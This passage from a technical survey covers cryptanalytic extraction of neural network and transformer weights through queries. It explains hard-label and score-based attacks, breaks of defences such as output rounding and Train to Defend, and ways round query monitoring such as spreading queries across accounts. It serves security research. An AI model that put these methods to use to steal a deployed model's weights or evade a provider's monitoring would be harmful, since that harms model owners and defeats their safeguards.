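The 100,000-parameter figure overstates how large a network the attack can handle. Its computing time grows as n·2^(n²+n+k) for n neurons in k hidden layers, which is about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers and 5 × 10³⁴ for ten neurons in two layers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test networks had at most four neurons, so nearly all of the parameters must have been weights on the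 inputs. The paper's own attack takes polynomial time and uses the shape of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the winning class changes.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how this works:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4)

Suppose the service reports only whether f is above 12. The answer is no at (0, 0) and yes at (10, 0), so the boundary lies between them. Queries at x₁ = 5, 2.5 and 1.25 return yes, yes and no, and continuing to halve the interval converges on x₁ = 5/3.

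From there the boundary follows the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 5 up to the point (2, 1), then the line 5x₁ − 4x₂ = 6. It bends at (2, 1) because the second neuron switches on there (2 + 2·1 − 4 = 0). This changes f from 6x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 before the bend to 5x₁ − 4x₂ + 6 after it, so the boundary's normal (perpendicular) vector changes from (6, −2) to (5, −4). The difference, (−1, −2), is the neuron's row (1, 2) times its outgoing weight of −1.

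The attacker can't just subtract one normal from the other, though, because labels are enough to find a normal's direction but not its length. To measure the direction, the attacker steps off the boundary by changing one input, then bisects along another input to return to it. Before the bend, a step of 0.1 in x₁ offsets a step of 0.3 in x₂, so the normal is some multiple of (3, −1). After the bend, it is some multiple of (5, −4). The neuron's weight row is a combination of these two vectors in unknown proportions.

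A second bend caused by the same neuron supplies the missing information. In a network with three inputs, the boundary is made of flat pieces that meet along lines. If the normals on either side of one bend point along (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0), the pieces meet along a line in the direction (−1, 2, 3), which is perpendicular to both. This line lies in the neuron's switching plane. At another bend, the normals (0, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 0) give the direction (−3, 1, −1). The neuron's row must be perpendicular to both lines, so it must be a multiple of (1, 2, −1). Two unrelated lines almost never lie in the same plane, so the attacker can also check whether two bends come from the same neuron.

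Carlini and colleagues call a point on such a bend a dual point, because it lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's switching surface. They find dual points by following the boundary in a straight line until the line leaves it. Finding each normal to the boundary takes many queries. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, it takes 3,071 bisections. To recover deeper layers, the attacker removes the layers already recovered, as in attacks that use scores.

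The attacker also needs each neuron's sign, but can no longer find it by measuring which side of the crease has the faster-changing output. Carlini and colleagues instead measure how far they can move along the boundary in each direction before it bends again. On the side where the neuron is active, it adds to the changes in later layers, so a later neuron tends to switch sooner. They ignore bends caused by neurons they have already recovered. One comparison is often wrong, so they take a majority vote over many dual points. If each comparison is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 of them give 99% confidence.

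The researchers tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. On a 256-core machine, finding the rows took about 16 hours and finding the signs took about 8.5. Every sign was correct, and most weights were accurate to at least 18 bits. This was a proof of concept that an outsider could not have carried out, because the researchers assumed that the earlier layers were already known perfectly and calculated the normals from the network's own weights instead of by bisection. Their timings also exclude sorting the dual points by neuron, which they estimated would take weeks for a million points.

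### Neurons that almost never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that hard-label extraction takes polynomial time. The claim assumes that the attacker can find dual points for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. But a neuron that is on for almost every input rarely bends the decision boundary. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on images of digits and clothing. In each layer, they looked for the neuron least likely to switch off and the one least likely to switch on. These probabilities fell exponentially with depth, and the number of dual points found for a neuron was roughly proportional to how often it switched.

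An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. A neuron that is always on, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, feeds into every neuron of the next layer. If the attacker leaves it out, the recovered rows of the next layer are slightly wrong, and collecting more dual points reduces the error only up to a limit. The researchers expect the same difficulty when the network returns scores instead of labels, since neither reveals a crease that no query reaches.

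They also offer a partial solution, cross-layer extraction. A persistent neuron's ReLU never does anything, so the neuron is just a linear function of the layer before it. Let y be that earlier layer's output, p and b the persistent neuron's row and bias, and z the output of the other neurons in its layer. A neuron in the next layer then computes

w·z + u(p·y + b) + c,

where w and u are its incoming weights and c is its bias. This is linear in z and y together, so the attacker can treat both as inputs and solve for w and the product u·p at once. With several persistent neurons, only mixtures of their rows can be recovered, but these are enough to reproduce the output as long as the neurons stay on. Ito and colleagues tested this on layers with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons. The recovered mixtures spanned the same space as the true rows, to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

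Whether extraction is polynomial depends on whether the goal is to recover every weight or to copy the network's behavior. The number of queries needed to recover the individual weights of a neuron that almost never switches off can grow exponentially with depth, and if the neuron never switches off, no number of queries is enough. A copy that agrees with the original on all but very rare inputs can be made without those weights. If n persistent and m dead neurons each change state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε, assuming no other errors.

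### From proof of concept to working attack

Two papers from 2026 address practical steps that the 2024 attack skipped. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the sorting of dual points. The 2024 method tests each pair of points by computing the rank of a large matrix. The new method instead estimates the neuron's row from each dual point separately. In a wide layer, these estimates point nearly along the true row or its opposite, so a single inner product shows whether two points belong to the same neuron. With 2,000 dual points, this cut the sorting time from 847 hours to about a minute.

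The other paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* by Ito, Miura and Todo, replaces the walk along the boundary with a test based on angles. The boundary's normal contains a multiple of a neuron's row only on the side where that neuron is on. Over many dual points, the angle between the normal and the row should therefore vary more on that side. The attacker has already measured the normals, so the test takes no new queries. In trained networks the raw angles are misleading, because the earlier layers stretch some directions and many neurons have similar rows, so the method corrects for both. With 50 dual points per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs in a digit-classification network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

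The table shows how much help each experiment gave the attacker.

| Attack | Network | Recovered | Help beyond labels and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 832 neurons | All rows and signs | Perfect earlier layers, exact normals, sorting of dual points |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, 832 neurons | Rows of the first layer and 238 of 256 in the second | Gradients used to find dual points |
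| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | MNIST, four layers of 64 | Rows of the first two layers and 26 of 64 in the third | None in recovering the rows |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, 2026 | MNIST and clothing pictures, four or six layers of 16 | All neurons except those always or almost always off | None |

Only the last row describes a complete attack by an outsider on trained networks. Carlini and colleagues have since demonstrated a complete attack, but on a purpose-built network whose weights did not come from training. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same function to each, leaves every label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot recover the original scores exactly. Ito and colleagues therefore judge their copies by whether the labels match.

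### Convolutional networks with an unknown architecture

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture and that every neuron connects to the whole previous layer. In a convolutional network, a neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image. The network applies the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at each position in the image. Many such networks then use max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window.

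A shared kernel helps the attacker because dual points from different neurons give information about the same weights. Chen and colleagues used this in the first label-only attack on networks with max pooling. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network for recognising digits, in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. The largest error in any weight was about 10⁻¹¹.

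*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that the attacker can work out the convolutional architecture from the rows that these attacks recover, without knowing it in advance. For example, a row for a 7 × 7 image has 49 entries. If the only nonzero ones form a 3 × 3 square, the kernel is 3 × 3. If the squares in other rows are always a multiple of two pixels away, the kernel moves two pixels at a time. A row with no zeros belongs to a fully connected layer. The number of different kernels is the number of output channels, and rows for patches at the edge show whether the network pads the image with zeros.

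Max pooling adds creases where two responses in a window tie for the largest. At these creases, the attacker recovers the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel, so the nonzero entries cover two squares instead of one. The attacker can infer the size and spacing of the pooling windows from which squares pair up.

The method works whether the network returns scores or labels, because both kinds of attack recover the same rows. Liu and colleagues report that it exactly identified the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries. They leave the widths of the fully connected layers to existing methods. The attack still needs precise arithmetic and the freedom to submit any input.

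### Rounding and noise

Rounding targets the second difference, which score-based attacks use to measure a crease. If the slope changes by s at x, then for a small step h,

f(x + h) + f(x − h) − 2f(x) = s·h.

If the service rounds every output to the nearest multiple of r, each output can be off by up to r/2. The middle output counts twice, so the total error can reach 2r and the relative error can reach 2r/(|s|h). In the two-neuron example, the slope along x₁ changes by 6 at (−1/3, 0). The table shows the effect of rounding to four decimal places at that point.

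| Step h | True second difference | Largest rounding error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000006 | 0.0002 | 3,300% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 3.3% |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.03% |

With the smallest step, all three outputs round to zero, which hides the crease. The attacker can take a larger step, but this works only if the step doesn't cross another crease. Rounding therefore protects a network when the rounding increment r is large compared with how much the output changes within one linear piece.

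*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT course project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tests rounding as a defence and an attack designed to overcome it. They rounded outputs to multiples of 2^(1−N). At N = 32 this changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion on average, yet the 2020 attack, which had succeeded in eight of nine runs without rounding, failed in all nine. Their own attack widens its step until the rounded output has changed by at least 64 levels, which keeps the error in the slope below about 1.5%. It also queries the midpoint to check that the step has not crossed a crease. It then recovers the neurons' rows from the differences between the slopes of neighbouring pieces.

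| Inputs, hidden neurons, output | N = 32 | N = 20 | N = 18 | N = 16 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 40, 20, 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These successful copies are much less accurate than those of the 2020 attack. Noman and colleagues count a run as successful if the copy's average error is under 50% of the average output, and even at N = 32 the best copies were off by about one part in 10,000. The defence also distorts the outputs less than the paper's title suggests, since rounding at N = 16 stopped most runs and changed the outputs by only about five parts per million. But N = 16 may not be enough to protect other networks. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers, the attack still succeeded at N = 8, with an error of about 11%.

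Larger steps also help against networks with smooth activations, which have no creases. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tested an attack on outputs rounded to four decimals. Increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.30 raised the attack's score for recovering the neurons' directions from 0.33 to 0.92.

Rounding alone may never be enough to prevent recovery, because a label is the coarsest kind of rounding and attackers can recover weights from labels. The points where a rounded score jumps from one value to the next also form a boundary, which an attacker can locate by bisection as precisely as the inputs allow.

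A larger step h also helps against random noise, in much the same way. If each output has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the second difference has standard deviation √6·σ. With σ = 10⁻⁴ and h = 10⁻⁶, the attacker in the example would have to average about 17 million measurements to reduce the noise to 1% of the signal. With h = 0.1, a single measurement is enough. A service can block simple averaging by giving the same noisy answer whenever a query is repeated, but this doesn't prevent the attacker from using a larger step.

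A service that returns only labels can make extraction harder by giving some wrong ones at random. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models under encryption, cites a theorem that bounds the protection this gives. If a fraction ρ of the answers are wrong, with ρ below one half, the number of queries needed for extraction grows by at most a factor of 8/(1 − 2ρ)², multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The first factor is 12.5 for ρ = 0.1 and 200 for ρ = 0.4, but in the second case the service would also give honest customers the wrong answer 40% of the time.

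Rounding the weights protects a network less than rounding its outputs, because the network still has sharp creases in slightly different places. In Noman and colleagues' tests, the 2020 attack still worked on networks with 16-bit weights and failed only at 8 bits. Low-precision arithmetic inside the network is a bigger obstacle, since it adds rounding errors at every layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers the existing query attacks inapplicable to its own large convolutional networks, partly because those networks compute in 16 bits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) found that rounding noise hid small differences at that precision, and fitted a wider network to the outputs instead.

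These measures do little to prevent distillation, which trains a copy on a model's outputs. *ES Attack* (2020) found that rounding the output probabilities to two decimals slightly improved its best copies.

### Training the network to resist

In 2025 Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University proposed *Train to Defend* (2025), which changes the weights themselves. NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025) announced it as the first working defence against this kind of attack. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

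L = L_task + λ·Σ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over chosen pairs of neurons in the same layer, with rows wᵢ and wⱼ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training pushes the paired rows closer together. Neurons with similar rows should switch at nearly the same inputs, so the attacker's measurement should mix the two rows instead of isolating one. Protecting the first layer can be enough, because the attack must recover that layer before it can continue. The defence adds no computation when the network answers queries. Existing attacks extracted unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but did not extract the protected ones within 48 hours.

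*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the defence had worked for a different reason. Neurons with similar weights can switch at different points. Along the line x₂ = 0, a neuron with weights (3, −1) and bias 1 switches at x₁ = −0.333, while one with weights (3.1, −1) and the same bias switches at −0.323. The gap is about 0.01, or 10,000 times a step of 10⁻⁶, so the attacker can still measure each neuron separately.

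The original attack failed at sorting its measurements by neuron. It assigns two measured rows to the same neuron if enough of their entries agree after rescaling. Suppose it measures (1, 2, 3, 4) at a critical point of one neuron and (2, 4, 6, 9) at a critical point of another. Dividing each row by its first entry gives (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 4.5), which agree in three entries out of four. If three are enough, the attack wrongly assigns both rows to the same neuron. One such mistake can link whole groups of measurements, and a protected network has many similar rows.

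Wu and colleagues' rule, SimBreak, uses all the entries that both measurements share. It finds the single factor that best scales one row to match the other, then checks the remaining difference. In the example, the best factor is 2.13 and the remaining difference is about 6% of the second row's length. First-layer measurements are usually accurate to about one part in a million, so a 6% difference clearly means the rows come from different neurons. The rule also applies the same factor to the biases, which separates neurons with almost identical rows.

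On six protected networks trained on MNIST, the new rule raised the share of recovered first-layer rows from 0% to 100%, with a relative error of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The attack needs numerical scores, and this result covers only the protected layer's rows, not the whole network. But the defence depended on keeping those rows hidden, and Wu and colleagues had described it as the only dedicated defence still believed to be effective.

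### Detecting suspicious queries

A service can also watch for signs of an attack. Bisection sends long runs of nearly identical inputs, most of which look like noise instead of photographs. According to *HE-OFT*, existing defences check whether a customer's queries look like a sweep of the input space, give misleading answers to unusual inputs, or make customers do some computation for each query. *QUEEN* (2024), for example, measures how sensitive each query is and distorts the answers accordingly. It is designed to spoil trained copies, but its results don't show how well it would work against parameter recovery. Even for trained copies, *ES Attack* got past the detection method it tested.

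The studies of attacks on protected networks also don't show whether those attacks would work against query filters, rate limits or monitoring. Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude these defenses. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with rate limits or audits, because their attack needs so many queries, but they did not test this.

The number of queries may be harder to hide than their form. In Chen and colleagues' label-only attack on the network with four layers of 64 neurons, the first layer took about 21 million queries, the second 1.8 billion and the third 4.9 billion. At 1,000 queries per second, the third layer alone would take about eight weeks. An attacker can split the queries among many accounts so that each looks less suspicious. A filter that has to read the queries fails if they are encrypted. And if the network runs on a device the attacker owns, the attacker can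 query it without the network's owner seeing the queries.

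## Recovering transformer blocks from chosen input vectors

Language models use the transformer, an architecture built from a stack of similar units called blocks. The attacks described so far don't carry over to it directly, because most current language models use smooth activations, which have no creases, and because their attention layers combine several inputs in a way that ordinary layers do not. Researchers found ways around both obstacles in 2026. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) describes recovering a complete block with about a million parameters. All of this work assumes that the attacker can feed arbitrary vectors straight into the part under attack and read the vectors or numbers that come out, which a chatbot's customers cannot do.

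### The parts of a block

A language model turns each input token into a vector of d numbers. Each block then updates these vectors in two steps, attention and a feed-forward layer.

Attention lets one token's vector take in information from the others. An attention layer has several heads, and each head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output (Q, K, V and O). To update the last token, a head multiplies that token's vector by Q and every token's vector by K, then takes dot products to get a score sᵢ for each token. The softmax function turns the scores of n tokens into positive weights that add up to one:

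αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

The head then multiplies every token's vector by V, averages the results using these weights, and multiplies the average by O. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

The feed-forward layer is a network with one hidden layer, like those in the earlier sections, and acts on each token separately. Before each of the two steps, the block normalises the vector by dividing it by its typical size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides x by √(ε + ‖x‖²/d), where ε is a tiny constant, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. After each step, a residual connection adds the step's input back to its output. If G is the feed-forward layer and x is the last token, the block computes

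z = x + attention output

block output = z + G(norm(z)).

### Curvature in place of creases

The ReLU attacks find a neuron by its crease, where a second difference is affected by that neuron only. Smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU have no crease. GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both are close to zero for very negative z and close to z for very positive z, and they bend gradually in between. The second difference is therefore nonzero almost everywhere, and every neuron contributes to it.

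A neuron with a smooth activation such as GELU looks like a ReLU at a large enough scale. GELU(4) is 3.9999 and GELU(−4) is −0.0001, so the neuron is almost linear on either side of its bend, and the slopes on the two sides differ by a multiple of its weight row. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) compare neighbouring linear zones and use higher-order derivatives to recover weights and biases for GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and other activations. For several of these, they found the rows easier to recover than with ReLU. Keeping the activation secret doesn't protect the network much, because an attacker can identify it from queries. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) extend extraction to further activations, including some cases where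 the network returns only labels.

The attacker can also use the curvature itself. For a layer f(x) = Σ vⱼφ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) with smooth activation φ, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

H(x) = Σ vⱼ φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ.

The matrix wⱼwⱼᵀ contains every product of two entries of neuron j's row. It is the same at every input, and only its coefficient changes. Each Hessian is therefore a different linear combination of the same matrices, and the attacker has to recover those matrices from the Hessians.

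Take two smooth neurons with the rows (3, −1) and (1, 2) from the earlier example, and suppose the attacker measures these Hessians at two inputs:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ | (10, −1) | (−1, 5) |
| H₂ | (19, −4) | (−4, 6) |
| H₂ − H₁ | (9, −3) | (−3, 1) |
| H₂ − 2H₁ | (−1, −2) | (−2, −4) |

A matrix of the form wwᵀ has determinant zero, so the attacker looks for combinations H₂ − λH₁ with determinant zero. The determinant is 49(λ − 1)(λ − 2), which is zero at λ = 1 and λ = 2. At λ = 1 the combination equals wwᵀ with w = (3, −1), and at λ = 2 it equals −wwᵀ with w = (1, 2). The signs of the rows remain unknown, because (−3, 1) gives the same matrix as (3, −1).

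*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies this idea to small transformers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. A feed-forward layer has many outputs, each with its own Hessian, so the researchers could get 16 mixtures from 8,193 queries around a single input of 64 numbers. The absolute cosine of the angle between each recovered direction and the true one, which would be 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. Random directions in 64 dimensions average about 0.1, so the attack clearly finds the neurons. But a cosine of 0.92 still means an angle of about 23 degrees, while the ReLU attacks recover rows to many decimal places.

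The approximate directions were still useful for making a copy of the layer. The researchers held them fixed, fitted the rest of the layer to further queries, and replaced the original layer in the classifier with the copy. The modified classifier gave the same answer as the original on over 92% of images and lost at most 1.24 percentage points of accuracy.

### Comparing the answers to x and −x

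Many language models use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums, g·x and u·x, and multiplies SiLU(g·x) by u·x. It then passes the product on through its output weights. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recover these layers by combining curvature with a comparison of the outputs at x and −x. It relies on the identity

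SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2).

If z changes sign, z/2 changes sign too, but (z/2)·tanh(z/2) does not.

With one input and one hidden unit, comparing the outputs at x and −x gives the gate weight g and the product c of the u weight and the output weight. Let the unit be f(x) = c·x·SiLU(gx), and suppose the oracle returns 5.2848 at x = 1 and 0.7152 at x = −1. Half the sum of these outputs is 3, which equals gc/2. Half the difference is 2.2848, which equals (gc/2)·tanh(g/2). Dividing the second by the first gives tanh(g/2) = 0.7616, so g = 2 and c = 3. Queries cannot separate c into its two factors, because doubling the u weight and halving the output weight leaves f unchanged.

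A real layer adds up thousands of such units, so one division is not enough. Shi and Fu first use Hessians to find the direction of each gate g. They then use half-differences, which don't depend on the gates' signs, to fit the gates' lengths and the products of the other weights. They query both small inputs, where tanh is nearly linear, and large ones, where it is nearly constant, because the gate's length affects the output differently in the two cases. Finally, they solve for the signs using linear equations from the half-sums.

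Shi and Fu tested this on trained layers from published language models. In high-precision arithmetic, the recovered versions of six layers from a Qwen model had median errors between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶ on new inputs, measured on 128 of each layer's outputs. For a Llama layer, they recovered the directions of all 8,192 gates but used only 256 input coordinates. For a Gemma layer, they used all 1,152 inputs and outputs, and the median error was below 1%. In four tests at the lower precisions that models normally run in, median errors rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of these tests reproduced every stored weight.

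### What queries can determine about attention

The scores in an attention head depend on Q and K only through their product. If a token were a single number, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 would give the same scores as weights of 6 and 1. In general, a matching change to K can cancel the effect of multiplying Q by any invertible matrix. The same is true of V and O. No set of queries can recover the four matrices separately, so attackers try to recover two products per head, a score matrix from Q and K and a value matrix from V and O. For heads of width 32, each product leaves 1,024 numbers undetermined, compared with one scaling factor for a ReLU neuron. Queries also cannot separate the normalisation gains from the matrices next to them.

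*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed that these products are easy to recover for a single head. The head returns one number and has a score matrix W and a vector v that turns each token into a value. If the input is a single token x, softmax gives it a weight of one and the head returns x·v, so d queries are enough to recover v.

With two tokens, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their scores, which the attacker can invert as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regression. Suppose the tokens, W and v are all single numbers. The query (1) returns 2, so v = 2. The attacker then sends the tokens 2 and 1, whose values are 4 and 2. The head returns 3.5, which is three quarters of the way from 2 to 4, so the weight on the first token is 0.75. The scores therefore differ by ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.0986. Since the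 last token is 1, the scores are 2W and W, which differ by W, so W ≈ 1.0986.

Each two-token query gives one linear equation for a column of W. In d dimensions, W has d columns of d numbers, so d² queries are enough to recover it, plus the d queries for v. If W has rank r, as it does when the head has width r, on the order of rd queries are enough. This works unless v = 0, in which case the head returns zero whatever W is.

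The inversion is sensitive to rounding when one token gets almost all the weight. An error of 0.0005 in the weight changes the recovered score difference by about 0.003 at a weight of 0.75, but by about 0.7 at 0.999. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore choose tokens that keep the weights away from 0 and 1. They prove that, under mild conditions on the head, on the order of d² queries still suffice when the outputs are slightly inaccurate.

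### Several heads at once

Real attention layers return the sum of several heads, so the attacker can't read off any one head's weights. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that the heads' parameters are not unique in general. For example, if two heads have the same score matrix, their combined output depends only on the sum of their value vectors. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, therefore merge such heads, discard any whose values cancel out, and recover the rest.

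To separate the heads, the attacker sends one altered token followed by m copies of the original. As m grows, the altered token's share of the attention weight falls in every head, but at a different rate in each. In a given head, this share is r/(m + r), where r is e raised to the difference between the two tokens' scores. If c is the difference between their values, altering the token changes the head's contribution to the output by c·r/(m + r).

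Suppose there are two heads, and the outputs for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4, after subtracting the output for the original token alone, are 2.75, 2.1, 1.7 and 1.4286. The sum of two such fractions is a ratio of polynomials with four unknown coefficients, which the four measurements determine. The denominator is m² + 5m + 6 = (m + 2)(m + 3), so the heads have r = 2 and r = 3. Their score differences are ln 2 and ln 3, and the numerators give c = 3 and c = 1. When the attacker repeats this with other tokens, they still have to work out which result belongs to which head. Kim and Kim match them using sums of the chosen vectors, because the score differences add up correctly only within the same head.

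For H heads and d-dimensional tokens, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or 1,525 when H = 6 and d = 8. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (2026), Wang, Lei and colleagues recovered a layer of this size to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. Larger layers are harder to recover because small errors in the outputs can cause large errors in the roots of the denominator. Kim and Kim used 180 digits in their calculations.

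Bhattamishra and colleagues also found a way to recover the attention weights when a ReLU feed-forward layer without biases follows the attention layer. Changing the sign of every token reverses the attention layer's output but leaves the attention scores unchanged, because each score multiplies two tokens together. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting the output for the negated tokens from the output for the original tokens removes the feed-forward layer's nonlinearity. The difference behaves like attention with a linear output.

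### A complete block in four stages

A full block is harder to recover because the attacker can't observe the attention or feed-forward layer directly. The feed-forward layer's input depends on the unknown attention weights, and the block adds that layer's output to the same unknown vector. Normalisation also distorts any change the attacker makes to the input. Zheng and colleagues address these problems by choosing inputs that make most of the block predictable. Their attacker sees only the block's output for the last token, and their attack works for feed-forward layers with ReLU or SwiGLU.

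Zheng and colleagues' attack first recovers the sum of all the heads' value matrices, which they call the aggregate map. The ReLU version uses sequences that end in a zero vector, which makes every attention score zero, so all tokens get equal weight in every head. In a one-dimensional block with no learned gains, for example, normalisation turns any positive number that isn't tiny into about 1, so the feed-forward layer adds a constant. Suppose the constant is 7 and the aggregate map is 4. If one of four tokens is positive and the rest are zero, attention returns 4/4 = 1 and the block returns 8. With two positive tokens, the block returns 9. The attacker sees the output rise by 1 when the share of positive tokens rises by a quarter, and can infer that the aggregate map is 4. In higher dimensions, the normalised vector still varies slightly, and they correct for this by refitting the same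 outputs. For SwiGLU, they compare very small inputs x and −x, because near zero the gated layer adds almost nothing to half the difference between the two outputs.

Zheng and colleagues then recover the feed-forward layer using single tokens. A lone token has an attention weight of one in every head, so the aggregate map is enough to calculate z. In the example, the token 3 gives z = 3 + 4 = 7. The block returns 14, so the feed-forward layer must have added 7. Repeating this with many tokens gives the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs. They fit a network to these pairs instead of taking second differences. The fitted network is about twice as wide as the real one, because networks of the right width often get stuck during training and miss some neurons. For ReLU, they merge the fitted neurons that bend in the same place and keep the most important ones. For SwiGLU, they calculate the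 fitted network's Hessians and follow Shi and Fu's approach.

The third stage separates the heads. The attacker now needs the attention output for longer sequences, which means working backwards through the feed-forward layer to find z. Several values of z may fit a single output, so the attacker makes a second query with the sign of every token reversed. This changes z to −z and gives another d equations for the same d unknowns. If a direct calculation fails, the attacker can start from a sequence of identical tokens, where z is known, and follow the solution step by step to the sequence of interest. Seven-token sequences with a special symmetry then give different mixtures of the same head directions, much as Hessians give mixtures of neurons. Once the directions are known, two-token queries give the value matrices, and inverting the softmax gives the score matrices. Each score matrix has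 low rank, so measuring a few of its rows and columns determines the rest.

Finally, Zheng and colleagues adjust all the recovered weights together to match the outputs of the complete block. This corrects many of the errors that the earlier stages leave. The table shows the number of queries for their largest ReLU block, which has 256-dimensional tokens, eight heads and 1,024 hidden neurons.

| Stage | Queries |
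|---|---|
| Aggregate attention map | 6,144 |
| Feed-forward layer | 163,840 |
| Separate heads | 185,648 |
| Joint refinement | 12,800 |
| Total | 368,432 |

### Results for the complete block

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 72 times, on blocks of five sizes, and it succeeded every time. The blocks ran in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic (FP64 and FP32) and in two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. BF16 is common in language models and keeps only two or three significant digits. The errors below are relative differences between the outputs of the original and recovered blocks on new random inputs.

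| Feed-forward layer | Parameters | Queries in FP64 | Queries per parameter | Error in FP64 | Error in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2,128 | 12,356 | 5.81 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.5% |
| SwiGLU | 2,592 | 13,486 | 5.20 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.6% |
| ReLU | 788,224 | 368,432 | 0.47 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.7% |
| SwiGLU | 1,049,088 | 268,088 | 0.26 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.8% |

The most important difference from the ReLU attacks of 2020, which depended on 64-bit outputs, is that this attack works in BF16. The output error is about as small as the format allows, since BF16 rounds numbers by up to about 0.4%. Individual weights are less accurate than the outputs. In BF16, the worst neuron had an error of 3.1% in the largest ReLU block and 8.9% in the smallest.

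Each query to the largest blocks returns 256 numbers, so the attack uses more data than the figure of 0.26 queries per parameter suggests. The attacker collects about 65 numbers per parameter for the SwiGLU block and 120 for the ReLU block, compared with about 30 in the 2020 attack on a single-output ReLU network.

Zheng and colleagues label their paper "Substantial AI contribution", a category in the disclosure policy of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. They used language models to help draft the text, work out derivations and proofs, and write and debug the code. They say they directed the research and checked all the results.

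Lin and colleagues' *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*, from November 2026, describes an attack on transformers with several layers. According to Zheng and colleagues, the attack scales the inputs up or down to separate the layers' effects, and handles SwiGLU and a known scheme for encoding token positions. Lin and colleagues tested it on small models with synthetic weights, run in 128-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 34 significant digits. The attacker saw the final vector for every token. The attack reaches deeper layers than Zheng and colleagues' but assumes much more precise and complete outputs.

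### The distance from a deployed model

The table compares the main experiments. In all of them, the attacker knows the architecture, including the number of heads or hidden units.

| Attack | Target | Weights | Output the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Curvature Cryptanalysis* | One feed-forward layer of an image classifier | Trained | The layer's output vector |
| Shi and Fu | One feed-forward layer of a language model | Trained | The layer's output vector |
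| Zheng and colleagues | One complete block | Random | The block's output for the last token |
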